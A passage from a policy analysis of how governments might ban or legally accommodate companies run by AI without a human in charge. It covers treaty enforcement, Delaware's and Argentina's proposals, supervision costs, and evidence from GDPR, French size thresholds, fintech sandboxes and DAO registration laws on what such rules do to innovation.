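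Countries' failure to agree on cloning did less damage than it might have. Many banned reproductive cloning under their own laws, and nobody has produced a confirmed cloned baby. But a country earns little by allowing reproductive cloning, which also requires doctors, a laboratory and a woman willing to carry the pregnancy. Hosting AI-controlled companies could bring in fees immediately, so a declaration with no penalties would probably do less to restrain countries that want to host them.

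### Whether governments would negotiate a ban

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, said in June 2026 that companies run by AI with no human in charge might have to be banned internationally, although he has often argued against heavier regulation of AI.

A token human could defeat such a ban. If a treaty forbids companies with no human in charge, Ana can pay someone $1,000 a year to be in charge of Lobby Snacks on paper. She does not need a foreign host, because she can use any member country's ordinary company form. In the model, this is a leak, and a ban cannot make hosting unprofitable once leaks exceed 20%.

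A treaty could require each member to check that the human has real power, but this would add a substantial monitoring cost to an otherwise cheap ban. Britain has more than 5 million registered companies. If an inspection took a few hours and cost $500, checking 1% of them each year would cost about $25 million, and a company could still expect to go decades without an inspection. Inspectors could save money by starting with companies that have few staff and directors who serve hundreds of others. Members would also have to trust one another's inspections, since a country with lax inspections could attract the companies others had caught.

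The objection is strongest against a ban that only requires a company to name a person, without making that person liable. It also applies to a common legal form, because a founder can avoid the form's duties by registering an ordinary company with a nominee.

For now, the larger obstacle is US opposition to international rules on AI. The US representative told the United Nations in September 2025 that the country rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. A treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Since a ban without the United States could not reach 80% of world demand, other countries would have to add a penalty for hosts, accept a partial ban or wait for American policy to change. Ball's remark does suggest, though, that some people close to the administration might make an exception for AI-controlled companies.

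The European Union is more willing to sign binding rules. In 2024 it and the United States, then under President Biden, both signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The convention requires members to ensure accountability when AI harms human rights, but it does not cover who may run a company. In 2020 the European Parliament said that AI systems should not have legal personality. The EU's AI Act provides for human oversight of certain high-risk systems, including many that hire and dismiss staff. That could affect a café run by an agent like Mona, but it would not stop software from managing a company. British regulators also prefer to hold humans accountable for what AI does, according to Trowers & Hamlins.

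The EU could refuse AI-controlled companies on its own, without waiting for a treaty. In the model, the host would then lose about 18% of its market but still gain 3.1, so hosting would continue. European customers, however, would avoid most of the harm that comes from buying directly from such companies.

### What a common legal form would need

Extending a legal form's protections to other countries takes agreement on more subjects than a ban does. Integration can start with one country, as people usually argue, and Delaware's draft supports this, since Delaware needs nobody's permission to create AICs. But a legal form created by one country covers only the companies that choose it, and its protections may not apply abroad.

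| Cost | For a ban | For a common legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Agree on what counts as AI control | Agree on that, and on capital, insurance and records |
| Monitoring | Find companies that hide AI control | Inspect registered companies and find the hidden ones |
| Enforcement | Close companies and block their trade | Pay foreign victims and stop software in other countries |
| Payments to holdouts | Exemptions or money for would-be hosts | Possibly a share of fees for countries that give up a cheaper form |

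Capital is the simplest example. Suppose Lobby Snacks trades in five countries and each requires it to keep $250,000 in a local bank. It would have to set aside $1.25 million, which few vending companies could afford. If the five countries agreed on a single deposit, it would need only $250,000. But an accident in Frankfurt could use up the whole deposit and leave nothing for someone injured in Madrid the following week. The countries would have to decide who gets paid first, or require the company to top up the deposit before it sold anything else.

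A shared register would cost less, because much of it already exists. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments set up a worldwide system that gives companies a 20-character legal entity identifier, so that banks can tell who they are dealing with. More than two million companies and other organisations have one. Adding a field for AI control would be cheap, and the Munich bottler could then look up Lobby Snacks before accepting its order. Most countries would rely on whatever the company declared, so ensuring that the entry was true would be expensive.

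### Recognition under Delaware's draft

Section 8012(c) of the Delaware General Assembly's draft would let the sandbox committee make agreements with outside regulators. Under these agreements, Delaware's participants could operate elsewhere, and entities authorised elsewhere could count as participants in Delaware. If Argentina and Delaware both pass their bills, they could use such an agreement to recognise each other's companies.

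The draft sets no standard that the foreign regulator has to meet. The committee could recognise companies from a country that requires no capital and keeps no record of what their software does. The committee would not have to publish the agreement.

The clause also conflicts with the rest of the draft, which requires every participant to own an AIC but forbids foreign companies from owning one. An Argentine automated company recognised under Section 8012(c) could form a Delaware subsidiary to own the AIC, but then it would hardly need recognition. Legislators could fix this by stating that a recognised foreign company may trade in Delaware in its existing form if it meets the same capital and record-keeping rules as an AIC.

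The US Constitution may also limit what states can agree to, because it requires Congress to consent to agreements between a state and a foreign power. Courts have read this requirement narrowly, and states make many minor arrangements with foreign governments without asking Congress. An exchange of records would probably be allowed without its consent. An agreement that opened the American market to foreign companies run by software might attract more attention, especially while a House committee is investigating the draft.

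Motor insurance is a better model for protecting victims. Under Europe's Green Card system, which dates from around 1950 and covers more than 40 countries, someone hit by a foreign car can claim from an office in their own country. That office pays the claim and recovers the money from the driver's insurer. Under a similar system for AI-controlled companies, a German office would pay the injured Frankfurt customer the €380,000 that the seized machines did not cover, then collect it from Lobby Snacks' insurer in Buenos Aires. The system works only if the company is insured and the insurer pays, so each country would have to guarantee its insurers' debts.

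### Stopping software in another country

A common form also needs a way to stop a company whose software runs abroad. Suppose German officials discover that Lobby Snacks, a Delaware company whose software runs in a data centre in Ireland, is selling contaminated drinks. Germany can seize the vending machines, but the software could go on ordering stock, moving money and selling in other countries.

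Delaware's administrator could dissolve the AIC for harming Delaware residents, but the draft does not mention harm to Germans. Other grounds, such as deceptive trade practices, might cover the case, but a German regulator would have to persuade Delaware to use them. An agreement under Section 8012(c) could solve this by committing each side to act on the other's request.

Speed would matter as much as legal power. A 2013 review for President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for evidence, while software can transfer a company's money in seconds. The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime offers a partial solution by requiring each member to have a contact point available at all hours. Through a similar network, countries could freeze an AI-controlled company's bank and computing accounts for a few days while a court considered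 the evidence. Members would need a way to compensate companies whose accounts were frozen by mistake, because a competitor could use a false complaint to shut a company down for a week.

### Competition to lower standards

Countries that welcome AI-controlled companies may compete for them. Milei wants Argentina to be the first country to let AI run a company (Lopez 2026, *Milei Wants Argentina to Be the First Home for AI-Run Firms*), and Delaware's officials want to attract these companies too. If companies started to choose Argentina, Delaware's Secretary of State could lower the state's minimum capital requirement without a vote in the legislature.

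American lawyers have argued about this kind of competition for half a century. William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, wrote in 1974 that Delaware was leading a "race for the bottom" by offering managers the rules they liked best. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that competition might improve the law, because investors would pay less for shares in badly governed companies, which gives managers a reason to choose states with good rules.

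Winter's argument applies to people who can see a company's rules and adjust the price, which may include Lobby Snacks' investors and perhaps large suppliers. It does not apply to an office worker hit by a falling machine, who never bought shares in the company or agreed to its terms. If insurance costs Lobby Snacks $50,000 a year and protects only strangers, a state that drops the requirement becomes more attractive to the company, and most of the people the company might injure live outside that state.

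After the *Centros* ruling, thousands of Germans formed British companies to avoid Germany's minimum capital of €25,000. Germany responded in 2008 by creating a version of its private company that founders can start with €1. Many small businesses benefited, and the old minimum had given creditors little protection. But the episode suggests that a country with a strict capital rule for AI-controlled companies would struggle to keep it if founders could freely use a neighbour's legal form.

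A worldwide minimum standard would prevent this, but it would need nearly as much agreement as a ban. An approach resembling the minimum tax would need less. Countries can let founders form AI-controlled companies anywhere and require the same insurance from every such company that sells to their residents. Each country that does so protects its own people immediately, even if no other country follows. The larger these countries' share of the world's customers, the less a host country gains by not requiring the insurance. This approach would not help with companies that hide that they are AI-controlled, or with harm to people who never dealt with the company. For those problems, countries that prefer integration would need the same inspections, shared records and emergency contacts as countries that prefer a ban.

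## What each option would do to innovation

Under a ban on AI-controlled companies, people could still use AI in companies they run. Software at Lobby Snacks could forecast demand, bargain with suppliers and answer customers, as long as Ana made whatever decisions the law reserved for a human. A ban would therefore sacrifice only the extra value of removing the last human decision-maker, which is much less than the value of AI to business as a whole.

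At present, companies may often lose value by letting AI run them without a human in charge. In Andon Labs' trials, AI agents made expensive mistakes that people had to correct. Many owners would therefore keep a human in charge whatever the law allowed, and they would lose nothing under a ban. Owners would lose more from a ban if AI agents became good enough to run a business alone.

### What the last human costs

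A responsible human who costs $100,000 a year is a heavy burden on one small company. If a hundred companies share her equally, each pays $1,000 a year and gets 20 of her 2,000 working hours.

| Companies she oversees | Yearly cost per company | Hours per company each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 | $10,000 | 200 |
| 100 | $1,000 | 20 |
| 1,000 | $100 | 2 |

A supervisor shared by a hundred companies has about 23 minutes a week for each. She could read a summary of Lobby Snacks' orders in that time and question any that looked odd, but in a more complicated business her oversight may be nominal. If supporters of a responsible-human requirement base its cost on a shared supervisor, they cannot fairly promise the protection that a full-time supervisor at each company would provide.

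The cost also depends on what the law makes her do. If Ana has to approve 200 proposals a day and spends two minutes on each, the work takes almost seven hours a day. At $50 an hour, that costs about $83,000 over 250 working days. If the law reserves only twelve major decisions a year for her, and each takes an hour, the cost is $600. One law requiring human control could therefore cost Lobby Snacks more than a hundred times as much as another. An exclusion law like Idaho's would cost the company nothing, because it does not require a human to do anything.

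Having to pay for a supervisor would most obviously hurt very small businesses. A website that sells printable crosswords and makes $300 a year cannot pay even $1,000 for one. But one person could own a thousand such websites through a single company and supervise them together. The websites would need separate companies only if they had different owners, or if the owner wanted to protect each website from the others' debts.

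A law that required human approval in advance would hurt businesses that depend on speed. Software that buys spare computing capacity and resells it within seconds cannot wait for a person to review each trade. It could still operate if the law counted limits set beforehand by a person as human control. Trading software at investment funds already works within such limits.

A few businesses might depend on having no owner. An escrow service could promise customers that nobody can change its rules or take its money, which Ana cannot fully promise while she controls the company. This is probably the best example of something only an ownerless company could offer, though customers would have nobody to turn to if the software had a fault.

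### Losing the successes along with the failures

Even a small yearly cost can prevent successful companies from being started if nobody can tell in advance which ones will succeed. Suppose 10,000 founders are each thinking of starting a company that costs $400 to set up and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning $1 million in its first year. The average payoff is $1,000, so each attempt makes $600 on average. If every company must also pay a supervisor $1,000 a year, each attempt loses $400 on average. Founders who care only about average profit will not start, including the about ten who would have succeeded.

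Something like this may have happened to mobile apps after May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. The law limited what developers could do with personal data and gave them new compliance work. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that about a third of the available apps left when the law took effect and that the rate of new entry fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within about a year fell almost as sharply as entry, so the missing apps included many that people would have used. Using a model of the market, the paper estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

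The finding that the GDPR drove apps out of the market is weak. Researchers pointed out in a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022) that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time. Google's store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day, over a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps after the GDPR and had been shrinking at a similar rate before it.

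The finding about new apps is stronger, because Janßen and colleagues found that entry also halved in Apple's store, which Google's clear-out cannot explain. They also surveyed 650 German app developers, and one in eleven said they had developed an app and then decided not to launch it. Still, the GDPR covered any app with users in the EU, wherever the developer was, so there was no unaffected group of apps to compare, and some other change in the market could have reduced entry in both stores.

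The same mechanism applies to integration as much as to a ban, though a supervision rule is unlikely to cut the number of new AI-controlled companies by exactly 47%. Delaware's $1,000 annual tax on an AIC would have the same effect on the 10,000 founders as a supervisor who cost $1,000.

Legislators could avoid most of this loss by requiring a supervisor only once a company succeeds. In the example, all 10,000 companies would then start. Even if each of the ten successes had to spend $100,000 on a full-time supervisor, the average value of an attempt would fall only from $600 to $500. But thousands of small companies would operate unsupervised, and a small company can still harm people, for example by selling a contaminated drink.

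### Rules that begin at a certain size

A rule that applies only above a certain size also gives companies a reason to stay below that size. In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with its own budget, form a health and safety committee and take on several other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) studied 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007. The share of firms holding patents generally rose with size but dipped suddenly just below 50 employees.

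Firms of that size could have been unusual for some other reason, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at what happened when foreign demand for a firm's products rose. Exporters usually responded by patenting more, but those with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, as if they did not want to grow. The researchers then used a model of the economy to estimate that the rules reduced innovation by 5.7% overall, enough to lower yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, unlike the dip, which was observed directly.

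An AI-controlled company might instead split into several smaller ones to stay below the threshold, as it could with a size cap. The threshold would then increase the number of companies rather than reduce innovation. Lawmakers could avoid a sudden jump in required supervision by making the hours rise gradually with sales.

The French rules deterred only minor inventions. Aghion and colleagues measured an invention's importance by how often later patents cited it and by how new its patent's text was, and the number of major inventions did not fall on either measure. Firms with big ideas apparently thought it was worth crossing the threshold. By analogy, a founder with an excellent idea for an AI-run business would hire the human and go ahead with it.

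That is more reassuring than the evidence from apps, where some of those lost would have succeeded. The two findings are compatible if the French firms could tell which inventions were important and app developers could not. Which finding is the better guide depends on how well founders can predict whether an AI-run business will succeed. AI agents started fifteen online businesses for Andon Labs and all of them lost money, which suggests that prediction is hard, but the sample is small and covers only a few days, so it proves little.

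### Whether a ban would steer invention towards people

Supporters of a ban can argue that it would improve innovation by redirecting it. If nobody may sell a system that replaces the last human in a company, developers have more reason to build tools that help people make decisions. Those tools might then improve, and developers might build fewer systems that replace people.

The French study supports the opposite conclusion. The rules in France shifted patents towards labour-saving automation, presumably because employing people had become more expensive. A ban on AI-controlled companies would require a company to have one human but leave it free to automate every other job. It would also give the company a strong reason to use as little of that person's time as possible. Sharing a supervisor among a hundred companies saves each of them $99,000 a year, so developers could earn a lot from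 software that makes this possible.

Some of that software would be useful. One program might pick out the three orders in 200 that a person ought to examine and explain what is odd about them. Another might simply press "approve" for that person. The law would influence which sells better. If the law requires only a name on a form, the second program is enough and is cheaper, but companies will pay for software that keeps a human well informed if officials audit supervisors without warning. So a ban could encourage the invention of software that helps people supervise, but only with the kind of checking that makes a ban expensive to enforce.

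### What a sandbox does for the firms in it

The best evidence on how integration might help innovation comes from British finance. In 2015, the industry's regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, created the first regulatory sandbox. Firms with a new product could test it on a limited number of customers for six months while a case officer helped them understand the rules. The regulator accepted 118 of the 375 firms that applied to the first five rounds.

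*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) covers the 56 of those firms with usable data. It compares how much each firm raised before and after entering the sandbox with how much was raised by firms that entered later. Over the two years after entry, firms raised about 15% (roughly $700,000) more capital. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by about half, from 6%. About 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating in 2022, compared with 60% of similar firms that had never taken part.

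The gains were larger for young and small firms and among foreign investors, who would have found it hardest to judge a firm themselves. They were smaller for firms whose chief executive already knew financial law. These patterns suggest that the sandbox helped by reassuring investors and guiding firms through the rules. But Cornelli and colleagues warn that entry was not random. The regulator chose the firms for their promise, and some may have put off raising money until they were admitted.

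A second study of the same sandbox strengthens that warning. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, matched sandbox firms with similar start-ups founded in the same year and industry. The sandbox firms did better than their matches, but the study found no sign that they did better after taking part than before. The regulator may have picked stronger firms.

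But other firms seem to have benefited. After a start-up entered the sandbox, more new high-growth companies appeared in its industry and existing ones raised more money. Hellmann and colleagues think imitation could explain this. Their example is a crowdfunding platform that agreed with the regulator to let investors certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Anyone who started a similar platform later could expect the regulator to accept the same method.

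Delaware's sandbox would probably be less useful to firms than Britain's. A British firm generally needed the regulator's authorisation to sell a financial product, and the sandbox made this easier to get. Ana needs no authorisation to let software run an ordinary LLC, so Delaware's sandbox would save her less trouble. Every AIC would also have to tell other companies that the state does not vouch for it, which would weaken any reassurance the sandbox gave investors.

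A British firm could apply for permanent authorisation at the end of its test, but an AIC's legal form might have expired by then. Spotlight Delaware quotes Patibanda-Sanchez as wanting to move the AIC from the sandbox into permanent law if the tests go well, but investors would have to guess whether legislators will agree.

Imitation would suffer most, because Delaware's draft would keep most of the programme's records secret, and a founder can copy an arrangement with the regulator only if she can find out about it. The two studies disagree about how the British programme benefited its participants, but Delaware's secrecy would put at risk the other benefit, to firms that copy them. Legislators could fix this with little effort by publishing a short account of each approval.

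### How many founders used the laws for DAOs

Advocates of a new legal form often argue that clear legal status attracts investment. Laws for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) offer a partial test of this claim, because several governments created a legal form for DAOs in the hope of attracting founders.

Wyoming's law took effect in July 2021, and about 500 DAOs had registered by October 2022, according to The Race to the Bottom's *Driving Innovation* (2022), which cites state records. It puts this at a tenth of the 5,000 DAOs in the United States. That seems to be a misreading, because its source, Kramer Levin's *The Rise and Recognition of the DAO*, gives nearly 5,000 as the number of known active DAOs, without limiting it to the United States. Wyoming's 500 would be about 8% of the roughly 6,000 DAOs that the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Primer on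 DAOs* (2022) reports for June 2022. An opinion article in CoinDesk (2022) refers to "only a handful", but the state's records are better evidence.

Kramer Levin counted fewer than five registrations in Tennessee by July 2022, when the law was only three months old. None of the best-known DAOs had registered in Wyoming. Utah's law came into force after these counts, in January 2024, as Nord (2023) had expected in *Comparison of Utah, New Hampshire, and Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organizations Legislation*. The Marshall Islands passed its law in 2022 and put a private body called MIDAO in charge of the registry, according to The Block's *DAOs recognized as limited liability companies by the Marshall Islands*. CoinDesk reported that DAOs were arriving there "in droves" but gave no number.

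These numbers are tiny for a company registry. Delaware formed 334,461 new entities in 2025, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*. At that rate, it forms 500 in about 13 hours. The state's hopes of earning money from AICs therefore look optimistic. At $1,000 each, 500 AICs would add $500,000 to the roughly $2.05 billion the division collects. Delaware would need more than 20,000 AICs to raise that revenue by even 1%.

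One reason for Wyoming's low numbers is that its law imposes more requirements on a DAO than on an ordinary LLC. According to The Race to the Bottom, founders must explain in a public filing how software manages the organisation, update that filing when the code changes, and accept that the DAO will dissolve if it does nothing for a year. Many of the registered DAOs did not comply. Delaware's AIC would have the same disadvantage compared with an ordinary LLC.

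Other reasons had little to do with company law. The CoinDesk article cites American tax rules, which become awkward once a DAO has foreign members. According to Blockworks' *DAOs Favor Classic Tax Havens, Pass Up Crypto-friendly US States*, a member of SushiDAO, which governs a cryptocurrency exchange, said it chose Panama partly because foundations there have no beneficial owners. A state that wants to know who is behind a company cannot offer the same advantage.

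DAOs also attracted a great deal of money while their legal status was unclear. The Harvard forum reports that their funds grew from $400 million to $16 billion during 2021, when most had no legal form and their members risked personal liability as partners. Much of that growth probably came from the boom in cryptocurrency prices, but unclear legal status does not seem to have kept investors away. By 2024 there were more than 12,000 DAOs, according to *Do you need a DAO?* (2024), which also cites the criticism that many are neither decentralised nor autonomous.

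The comparison is limited because DAOs mostly deal with other users of cryptocurrency, who may not care whether a court recognises a DAO. Lobby Snacks needs landlords, suppliers and a bank, so legal status is worth more to it. Wyoming's amended law also requires at least one natural person to control a DAO at all times, so its numbers don't measure how many founders want a company with no human in charge.

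### Whether limited liability would bring growth again

According to Centuro Global's summary, Milei argues that every technological era since the Dutch East India Company in 1602 has needed limited liability as a legal innovation, and that AI now needs its own version.

But economies have grown fast without offering limited liability to every business. Britain's Industrial Revolution was well advanced by 1800, over half a century before Parliament made limited liability generally available in 1855. California grew quickly while holding shareholders personally liable for a share of their company's debts, a rule it kept until 1931. Limited liability did help with projects that needed money from thousands of strangers, and many British canals and railways relied on special Acts of Parliament that granted it.

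Even if Milei is right about the past, it is unclear what his bill would add. Ana already has limited liability through her LLC, and Argentine entrepreneurs can already form companies with it. Limited liability protects owners, and an ownerless company has none. It encourages people to invest in businesses they do not run, and it does so equally well whether a human or software runs them. The bill would add permission to remove the human, and nothing in the history of limited liability shows how much that is worth.

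There is also some evidence that liability can encourage innovation. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that liability raised the average firm's research spending relative to sales by about 15%, likely because firms worked on safer designs. Research spending rose with liability at low and moderate liability costs, and fell only when those costs were very high. Hellmann and colleagues cite the study as showing that lower liability can lead to more innovation, but that applies only to the firms with very high costs. An AI-controlled company with $100,000 to lose is at the low end of the range, where more liability might lead to more safety research if the company could pay for it.

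### What a country loses when companies go abroad

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that autonomous business is coming anyway and that "the only open question is where it finds a home". The effect on innovation depends on whether the inventive work moves or only the company's registration. Ana could register Lobby Snacks in the Cayman Islands and stay in Delaware with her programmers. Delaware would lose a fee and perhaps some legal work, and a cheated supplier might find the company harder to sue, but the invention would still happen in Delaware.

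Mike Selig, a lawyer, told Blockworks that American courts and regulators would not respect the offshore legal forms that DAOs were choosing. He also thought that many DAOs would rather be in the United States if it offered a suitable form. His view partly supports Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez. But Wyoming did offer a form, and many DAOs still went abroad, so offering a legal form does not keep companies that are leaving for lower taxes or more secrecy.

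The effect on innovation also depends on what a ban forbids. If a country forbids only the formation of AI-controlled companies, founders can register abroad and keep selling to its residents, who lose very little. If it forbids these companies to sell to its residents, founders cannot avoid the ban by moving abroad, just as app developers could not escape the GDPR by leaving Europe, and residents lose the products. A ban on formation alone therefore does less harm to innovation because it is easier to escape, but it also protects people less.

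If a country bans AI-controlled companies, some of their work could move abroad along with their registration. A developer that wants to learn how AI-run shops treat customers has to run some, and it will do so where that is legal. Its engineers may stay at home, but the shop staff, local suppliers and practical experience will be abroad. China's ban on Bitcoin mining likewise sent machines abroad, although a business with local customers is harder to move.

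### How integration could reduce innovation

Letting AI-controlled companies in can also destroy useful businesses, because dishonest companies can make suppliers unwilling to trade with honest ones. Suppose a bottler sells Lobby Snacks $1,000 of lemonade on credit. The lemonade costs the bottler $920, so it makes $80 if the company pays and loses $920 if it does not. If one AI-controlled company in ten never pays, and the bottler cannot tell which, it loses an average of $20 per order and will refuse to supply any of them, including the honest ones. The bottler would trade only if fewer than 8% of them never paid.

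The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the market for used cars. A legal form can solve it by giving the bottler some assurance, such as a deposit that covers unpaid bills. It can also make the problem worse by giving official status to companies that nobody has checked.

Some Argentine lawyers expect the second result. In *Milei looks to lay the foundations to create 'non-human companies'* (Pollio, 2026), Pablo Serdán said that the bill would protect an automated company's code from scrutiny unless a court ordered otherwise, so a victim would have to sue before learning what went wrong. He also said that FATF is suspicious of such organisations because they tend to hide the people responsible. If banks shared that suspicion, an honest founder might find it harder to open an account for an automated company than for an ordinary one, which would discourage the investment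 that the government wants the new form to attract.

A single disaster could do more damage to innovation than many small frauds. If an AI-controlled company poisoned hundreds of people, legislators might ban all such companies, including the careful ones. But a scandal does not always lead to a ban. In 2016 hackers stole investors' money from The DAO, an early, now-defunct investment fund of this type, according to LexBlog. People went on creating DAOs, and Wyoming passed its law five years later.

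Driverless taxis give a better idea of when a backlash spreads. In October 2023, a Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxis about a year later. Waymo, a competitor, kept its permits and continued to expand. The state had treated the two companies separately, and it publishes reports of their collisions, so the public could compare them. Under Delaware's draft, most reports of accidents at AICs would be secret, so after a serious accident at one AIC, people would have little reason to believe that the others were safer.

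This gives the industry a reason to want strict rules. Suppose AI-controlled companies are worth $100 million a year to a state, and a disaster would lead it to ban them for ten years, costing it $1 billion. If compulsory safety tests cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 5% to 2%, they would save an average of $30 million a year in lost business, not counting the harm to victims. Tests that cost $10 million a year would leave the industry better off. But this saving would not lead Lobby Snacks to buy tests voluntarily, because it would pay for its own tests while sharing the benefit with every other company, including those that did no testing.
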